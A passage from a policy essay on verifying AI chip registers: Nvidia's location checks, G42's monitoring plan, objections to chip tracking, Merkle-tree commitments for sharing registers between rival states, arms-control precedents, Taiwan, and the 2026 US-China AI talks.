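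The requirement would be most useful if Nvidia compared the number of chips each customer enrolled with the number that customer bought. Otherwise, a neocloud with 10,000 chips could enrol 9,000 and pass every daily check. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's chief executive said that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. But a complete count of deployed chips does not explain the gap of about 50,000 in Megaspeed's own chip balance.

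Nvidia also says it will continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery. These visits could cover Hopper chips and chips in storage, which the signed daily checks miss. For a register, Nvidia or BIS would need to record which chips the visitors examined and how they chose them.

### G42's plan

Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, plans to build monitoring, location checks and cryptographic tracking into its data centres to give a continuous view of how it uses advanced US chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior US official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", and G42 suggested extending it to partners in Pax Silica, a US-led technology initiative.

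This could provide more evidence than Fleet Intelligence, because it would show how the chips are used as well as where they are. But so far it is only a plan, and G42, the company behind it, needs American approval to buy chips. G42 would also run the data centres that the system monitors, so outside inspectors would still need to test it. For example, they could disconnect a few servers without telling the monitoring staff and see how soon the system reported them missing.

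### The case against tracking chips

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that tracking every advanced chip in real time is not feasible at scale. He adds that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's customers, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. He also thinks smugglers could send location signals through other computers or turn off location reporting.

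The point about context is correct, but a register has separate fields for the owner, operator and tenant, so a location check has to confirm only the location field. A daily reply would be enough to detect a chip that had been moved abroad, so the check does not have to run in real time.

His claim about rerouting signals is true of methods that guess a location from an internet address, but rerouting does not defeat a properly timed test, because sending the request through another computer makes the response take longer. Switching the function off would work only until someone asked why all the chips in a hall had stopped responding. IAPS replies more broadly that a check can be valuable even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion harder.

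There is also evidence that the basic technique works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund refers to working prototypes on H100s and quotes Nvidia as saying that location software is "technically feasible to develop". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline informed by interviews with seven professors, calls a delay-based system practical. However, results from prototypes or from 100,000 monitored chips don't show how the method would perform on 10 million. If 1% of replies from correctly located chips arrived too late, testing every chip once a day would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. Raising an alarm only when a chip failed three independent tests would reduce that to about ten, but failures caused by a badly routed cable would not be independent, because the cable would delay all three replies.

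The security objection is harder to dismiss. Hoefer warns that tracking functions could give attackers a new way into the chips and reveal where sensitive sites are. David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, made a related argument in 2025 about backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system: "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted by PC Gamer).

Defenders answer that a location check need not be hidden or able to control the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the owner could install and control the software, which would have no access to customers' data and no power to disable the chip. Fleet Intelligence mostly fits that description, since operators install it themselves and can read its code. An attacker who tampered with an update could still reach every server that installed it. Operators can reduce this risk by testing updates first and limiting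 the program's access to the rest of the server.

The fear of revealing locations is a weaker argument against checking a register, because the register already contains each site's address. Location tests add little information about declared clusters, although the times when chips stop responding could reveal that a site is under repair or moving equipment. Landmark operators should therefore keep only the result and date of most tests, and delete the detailed measurements once nobody needs them to investigate a discrepancy.

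Hoefer's last objection is that honest companies would bear most of the burden while smugglers found ways around the rules. Some sellers share this concern. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of the server company International Computer Concepts, who complains that customers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks now face a new layer of compliance. But he says his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. The burden is easier to justify if a successful check replaces some paperwork.

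Hoefer would prefer better vetting of customers, closer supervision of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. A register needs these as well as location checks, because none of them shows whether 200 chips have left a data hall, and a location check cannot show who is using the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace institutional enforcement and whether they will damage trust in American technology. Technical controls cannot replace enforcement, because someone still has to visit a site that stops responding to location checks.

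A government may distrust the software even if it is harmless. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denied. Nvidia's own service evaluates the signed measurements, so a government that distrusts the company has little reason to accept the result. For a treaty, both sides would need to be able to inspect the software, run landmarks and check the signatures themselves.

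## Sharing the register between states that distrust each other

Even if both sides trusted the software for location checks, each would still need the other's list of chips to know what to check, and handing over that list is risky. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. They regard this as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

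### What a leaked register would reveal

Most very large sites are not secret, and Epoch AI's public list gives addresses for many of them. A leaked register would also reveal the smaller clusters, the tenants of each hall and which chips run military work. In the invented distribution used earlier, the 200 largest clusters hold 74% of registered capacity, so an attacker would need only a short list of targets. The risk is more than theoretical under the MIRI draft, because its "Protective Actions" against a forbidden project can include sabotage and military strikes.

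Thieves would be more interested in chips in transit. A truckload of 1,000 H100s is worth about $30 million, and anyone who could read the draft's 14-day transfer notices would know when to expect it. Competitors could tell from a large delivery of new chips that a company was preparing a big training run, months before it announced anything.

A government can also misuse records about its own companies. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. An official who can see every tenant could, for instance, pressure a political opponent's cloud provider. They suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

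### Three ways to hold the records

Under the simplest arrangement, one international body holds every full record. Its staff can notice the same chip identifier in two countries and draw up a chip balance for the whole world. But a single theft would expose every member's records. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which keeps confidential files on chemical plants. States may also suspect the body's inspectors of spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

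States could instead keep their own registers and exchange only summaries, such as the number of chips of each model. A leak would then do little harm, but a false summary would be hard to expose. Suppose a state reports 440,000 chips, and an informant then reveals 30,000 at a site missing from its register. Before inspectors see the register, the state can add the site and take 30,000 chips off other entries, so that the total is still 440,000.

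A cryptographic commitment lets inspectors detect this kind of rewriting. Each state keeps its records at home but gives the other states a short code calculated from all its records. When inspectors later ask for an entry, they can check it against the code. An entry that the state added or changed afterwards will not match.

| Arrangement | Who can falsify | Who can leak | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
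| One international body | The state when it reports, or staff and hackers later | Staff, hackers or spies, for all members at once | A state can stop reporting, and the body can withhold data from a member |
| National registers with summaries | The state, at any time | The state's own officials, while rivals can leak only totals | A state can refuse to show the entries behind a total |
| National registers with commitments | The state, but only before it commits | The state's own officials, and inspectors for the entries they see | A state can refuse to reveal an entry, but inspectors know which one |

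The best choice for rivals is probably to combine commitments with totals for each chip model, because nobody can calculate a chip balance from commitments alone. A more ambitious option would build on a proposal by Harack and colleagues for a data centre that can process secret data and that both sides have verified. Two states could load their full registers into it and release only the totals and any duplicate identifiers. The centre would take years to build and verify, whereas a commitment needs only ordinary software.

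### How a cryptographic commitment works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a fixed-length code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A state with 1,048,576 records would use a hash function as follows.

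1. It writes each record in an agreed format, with the fields described earlier, such as the chip's identifier, model and location.
2. It adds a fresh 256-bit random value to each record.
3. It hashes each record together with its random value, which gives 1,048,576 hashes.
4. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288. It repeats this until one hash remains, after 20 rounds.
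5. It gives that top hash to the other states, along with the date and the number of records, and keeps everything else.

This structure is called a Merkle tree, after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who devised it in the late 1970s. Suppose an inspector later asks for record 700,000. The state reveals the record, its random value and 20 further hashes, one from each level of the tree. The inspector hashes the record with its random value, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this step with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the top hash, the record was in the register on the day the state committed. The 20 hashes take only 640 bytes. Doubling the register adds one hash to each proof, so a proof for a register of 10 million records would need 24.

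The random value protects the records that the state has not revealed. One of the 20 hashes belongs to the neighbouring record, which an inspector could try to guess because serial numbers often follow a pattern. If a record contained only a serial number with a billion possibilities, one of 1,000 known sites and one of ten chip models, there would be 10¹³ combinations. A single graphics card that tests 10 billion hashes a second could try them all in about 17 minutes, so every record an inspector opened would expose a second one. Adding an unknown 256-bit value to each record creates far too many combinations to try. The state needs new random values for each update, or a rival could tell from an unchanged hash that the neighbouring record had not changed.

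A state could give different top hashes to different governments, so every top hash should be published. Governments may also distrust each other's hash functions. The US National Security Agency designed SHA-256, and China has its own standard, SM3. A state could build one tree with each function and submit both top hashes. It would then have to break both functions to change a record later without detection.

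### What a commitment does not prove

A commitment proves only that a record has not changed since the state committed to it. If the state wrote that a hall held 10,000 chips when it held 8,000, the false record will still pass the test. If it left out cluster D, the undeclared cluster in the first section, the omission will not show in the top hash.

Commitments do make the other checks harder to evade. Inspectors can choose record numbers at random, ask the state to open those records and then look for the chips. If 40,000 of 10 million registered chips are missing from their halls, about 750 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, as calculated earlier. Inspectors can also pick chips from a maker's sales ledger and ask the state for their records. If the state cannot produce a record, the chip was not in its register. This second test can reveal omitted chips only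 if their maker supplied an honest ledger.

The treaty can't let a state decline even a few requests without consequences. A random sample of 750 records would include about three of the missing chips on average. A state allowed to refuse 1% of requests could decline seven, which would usually be enough to avoid all the requests for missing chips. Losing the random values would not be a good excuse, since a million of them take up only about 34 megabytes.

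A state might also list one chip at two addresses and reveal whichever record suited it. The treaty can prevent this by having each chip's identifier determine where its record goes in the tree, so that each chip has only one possible position. With 64-bit identifiers, each proof would need up to 64 hashes instead of 20, and it could show which nearby positions were empty.

The secrecy is also weaker for large sites. If inspectors open 750 random records out of 10 million, a site with 100,000 chips is almost certain to appear among them, while a site with 1,000 has a 7% chance. Exposing the large site is tolerable because satellites can usually find it anyway. A small military cluster would usually stay hidden from a rival's target planners, but it would also rarely be inspected.

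### New START

The closest precedent for exchanging a list of individually numbered objects is New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Twice a year the two governments exchanged full databases of these weapons' numbers, types and locations, and between exchanges they notified each other of changes, usually within five days.

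Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to protect design secrets. The hosts did not know beforehand which missile the inspectors would choose, so they risked being caught if they gave a false figure for any missile. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

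The exchange broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States responded by withholding its twice-yearly data and then most notifications. Both governments said they would continue to respect the limits, but each had less and less evidence that the other was doing so. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Putin met that November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

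A similar breakdown would make a chip register useless much sooner. Missiles stay in service for decades, so an old database still describes most of the force. If a country's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as world chip sales recently have, a list last updated three years earlier would cover about 6% of that capacity.

A chip register would also have to handle far more events than New START, which produced about six notifications a day. Repairs alone could require 2,740 approvals a day for a stock of 10 million chips, as calculated earlier. The two governments owned all the missiles and never sold them, whereas companies buy, rent and resell chips across borders.

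New START's lists also did little to help an attacker, because each side already knew where the other's silos were, and a list of submarine missiles does not show where a submarine is at sea. A data centre cannot move, so an address that was previously secret stays useful to an attacker for years, which is a good reason not to copy New START's full exchange of records. However, a chip treaty can tolerate more error than a missile treaty, because a few hundred missing chips can't train a very large model in a useful time, while a single hidden missile can destroy a city.

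### Chemical-weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 members, is closer to a chip register because it covers private industry. Its central register is held by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States declare any chemical weapons within 30 days of joining. Each year they also report the plants that make or use certain industrial chemicals above set quantities, with national totals for production and trade. Confidentiality rules let states classify what they submit, and site staff can cover displays or log off computers before inspectors enter a sensitive area.

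The Chemical Weapons Convention worked well for states that had decided to disarm. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. It worked less well in Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries removed and destroyed. Inspectors from the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it many times. In 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. The OPCW had wide inspection rights and had known for years that the list was incomplete, but it had not been able to complete it.

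Chemicals have no serial numbers, so the OPCW compares the quantities that importers and exporters report. These often disagree because of different rounding, dates or reporting rules. A chip register could match individual identifiers instead. But it would also have to follow each chip after the sale, because a chip can change owners several times and still be worth hiding, while a factory uses up most of the chemicals it buys.

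### States that do not join

A register shared only by the United States and China would cover most of the world's chips. If Epoch AI's estimated shares of recent capacity also apply to the world's total stock, other countries have about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 100 clusters the size of cluster D. Scher and colleagues think that an agreement limited to the two countries would hold back AI development for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

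Their draft would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would pressure those that refused with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. The chemical convention applies milder pressure. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading one group of listed chemicals with states outside it, which gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

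Members can also keep a record for a state that doesn't join. If that state makes no chips and members have shipped it 80,000, it holds at most 80,000 plus any smuggled chips. Members can lower this limit when they buy chips back, but they can't confirm where the rest are. For a state with its own chip factories, members would have to rely on satellites and intelligence.

Some states may have good reasons not to join. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead the agreement, so a state such as India or France would have to give two foreign powers details of its clusters while having much less say over the rules. Commitments would make joining easier, because a smaller state could keep its records at home and show inspectors only those they requested.

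### Taiwan

Taiwan is important to a register because TSMC, the main maker of advanced AI chips, has most of its factories there. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and would probably reject a treaty that listed it as a state. Taipei would reject one that had China report Taiwan's chips, which would also make China's total misleading by including chips it does not control. Washington is unlikely to insist on statehood for Taiwan. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

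Other organisations have found ways around this problem. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". The IAEA does not treat Taiwan as a state but still inspects its nuclear material, under a 1971 agreement that also involves the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such arrangement, which left Taiwan's companies exposed to trade limits meant for states that had refused to join.

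A register could follow the trade example and list chips by territory, with a clause stating that the list does not affect claims of sovereignty. Inspections would be harder to arrange. Taiwan is unlikely to admit Chinese officials to TSMC's factories, where they could learn trade secrets, and Beijing might not accept a count made only by Americans. Inspectors from countries that both sides accept could count the chips leaving the factories. TSMC could also commit cryptographically to its list of chip identifiers, so that China could later check individual entries without receiving the whole list. Beijing might still object to any procedure that let Taiwan's authorities sign the result.

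### Independent verification by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues assume that neither power will accept an international inspector's word on a matter of national security, so their draft lets each run its own checks. For a register, this means each power can choose its own sample, bring its own equipment and calculate the hashes with its own software.

There is a strong argument for letting each state check results itself, because a state that cannot do so to its own satisfaction will probably act on its suspicions. But this gives more people access to the secrets. If each organisation with a full copy of the register has a 5% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one such leak over ten years is 40% with one copy and 64% with two. With cryptographic commitments, each state's team would see only the entries it had asked for.

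Two teams can also reach different conclusions about the same hall. If the Americans count 9,700 chips on Monday and the Chinese count 9,900 on Friday, repairs may explain the difference, or someone may have returned 200 chips in between. The treaty should let both teams see the same records for the same date and compare their raw counts before either accuses anyone. It would still need a procedure for disagreements that remain, because a council that decides by consensus can't settle a dispute between its only two members.

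### The US–China talks of 2026

No public account of the American and Chinese talks on AI up to early December 2026 mentions exchanging data about computing capacity. The talks have mainly concerned dangerous incidents. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting such incidents to each other. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that they had not specified which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

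The November agenda was also about models and incidents. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 expected the two sides to discuss how to classify risks, when to report an incident and how to include other countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. On the same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the talks as technical, with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

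After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced on 20 November that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details. The leaders also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the dialogue's next session would be on 27 November. No public report of its results is known, and the governments may have discussed computing capacity in private.

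A treaty with a shared register looks unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A central international register looks especially unlikely, since Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any global regulation or control of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. A US-China arrangement would fit better with his talk of joint guardrails.

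Even the incident channel depends on groundwork that a register would also need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Washington may need China's data more in the future. TechRadar quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tries to develop its own. If that continues, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's capacity. The two countries could start with a very small exchange. China's industry ministry already publishes a national total for AI computing, and it could state whether the figure counts 16-bit or 32-bit operations. The United States could publish a total in the same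 unit.
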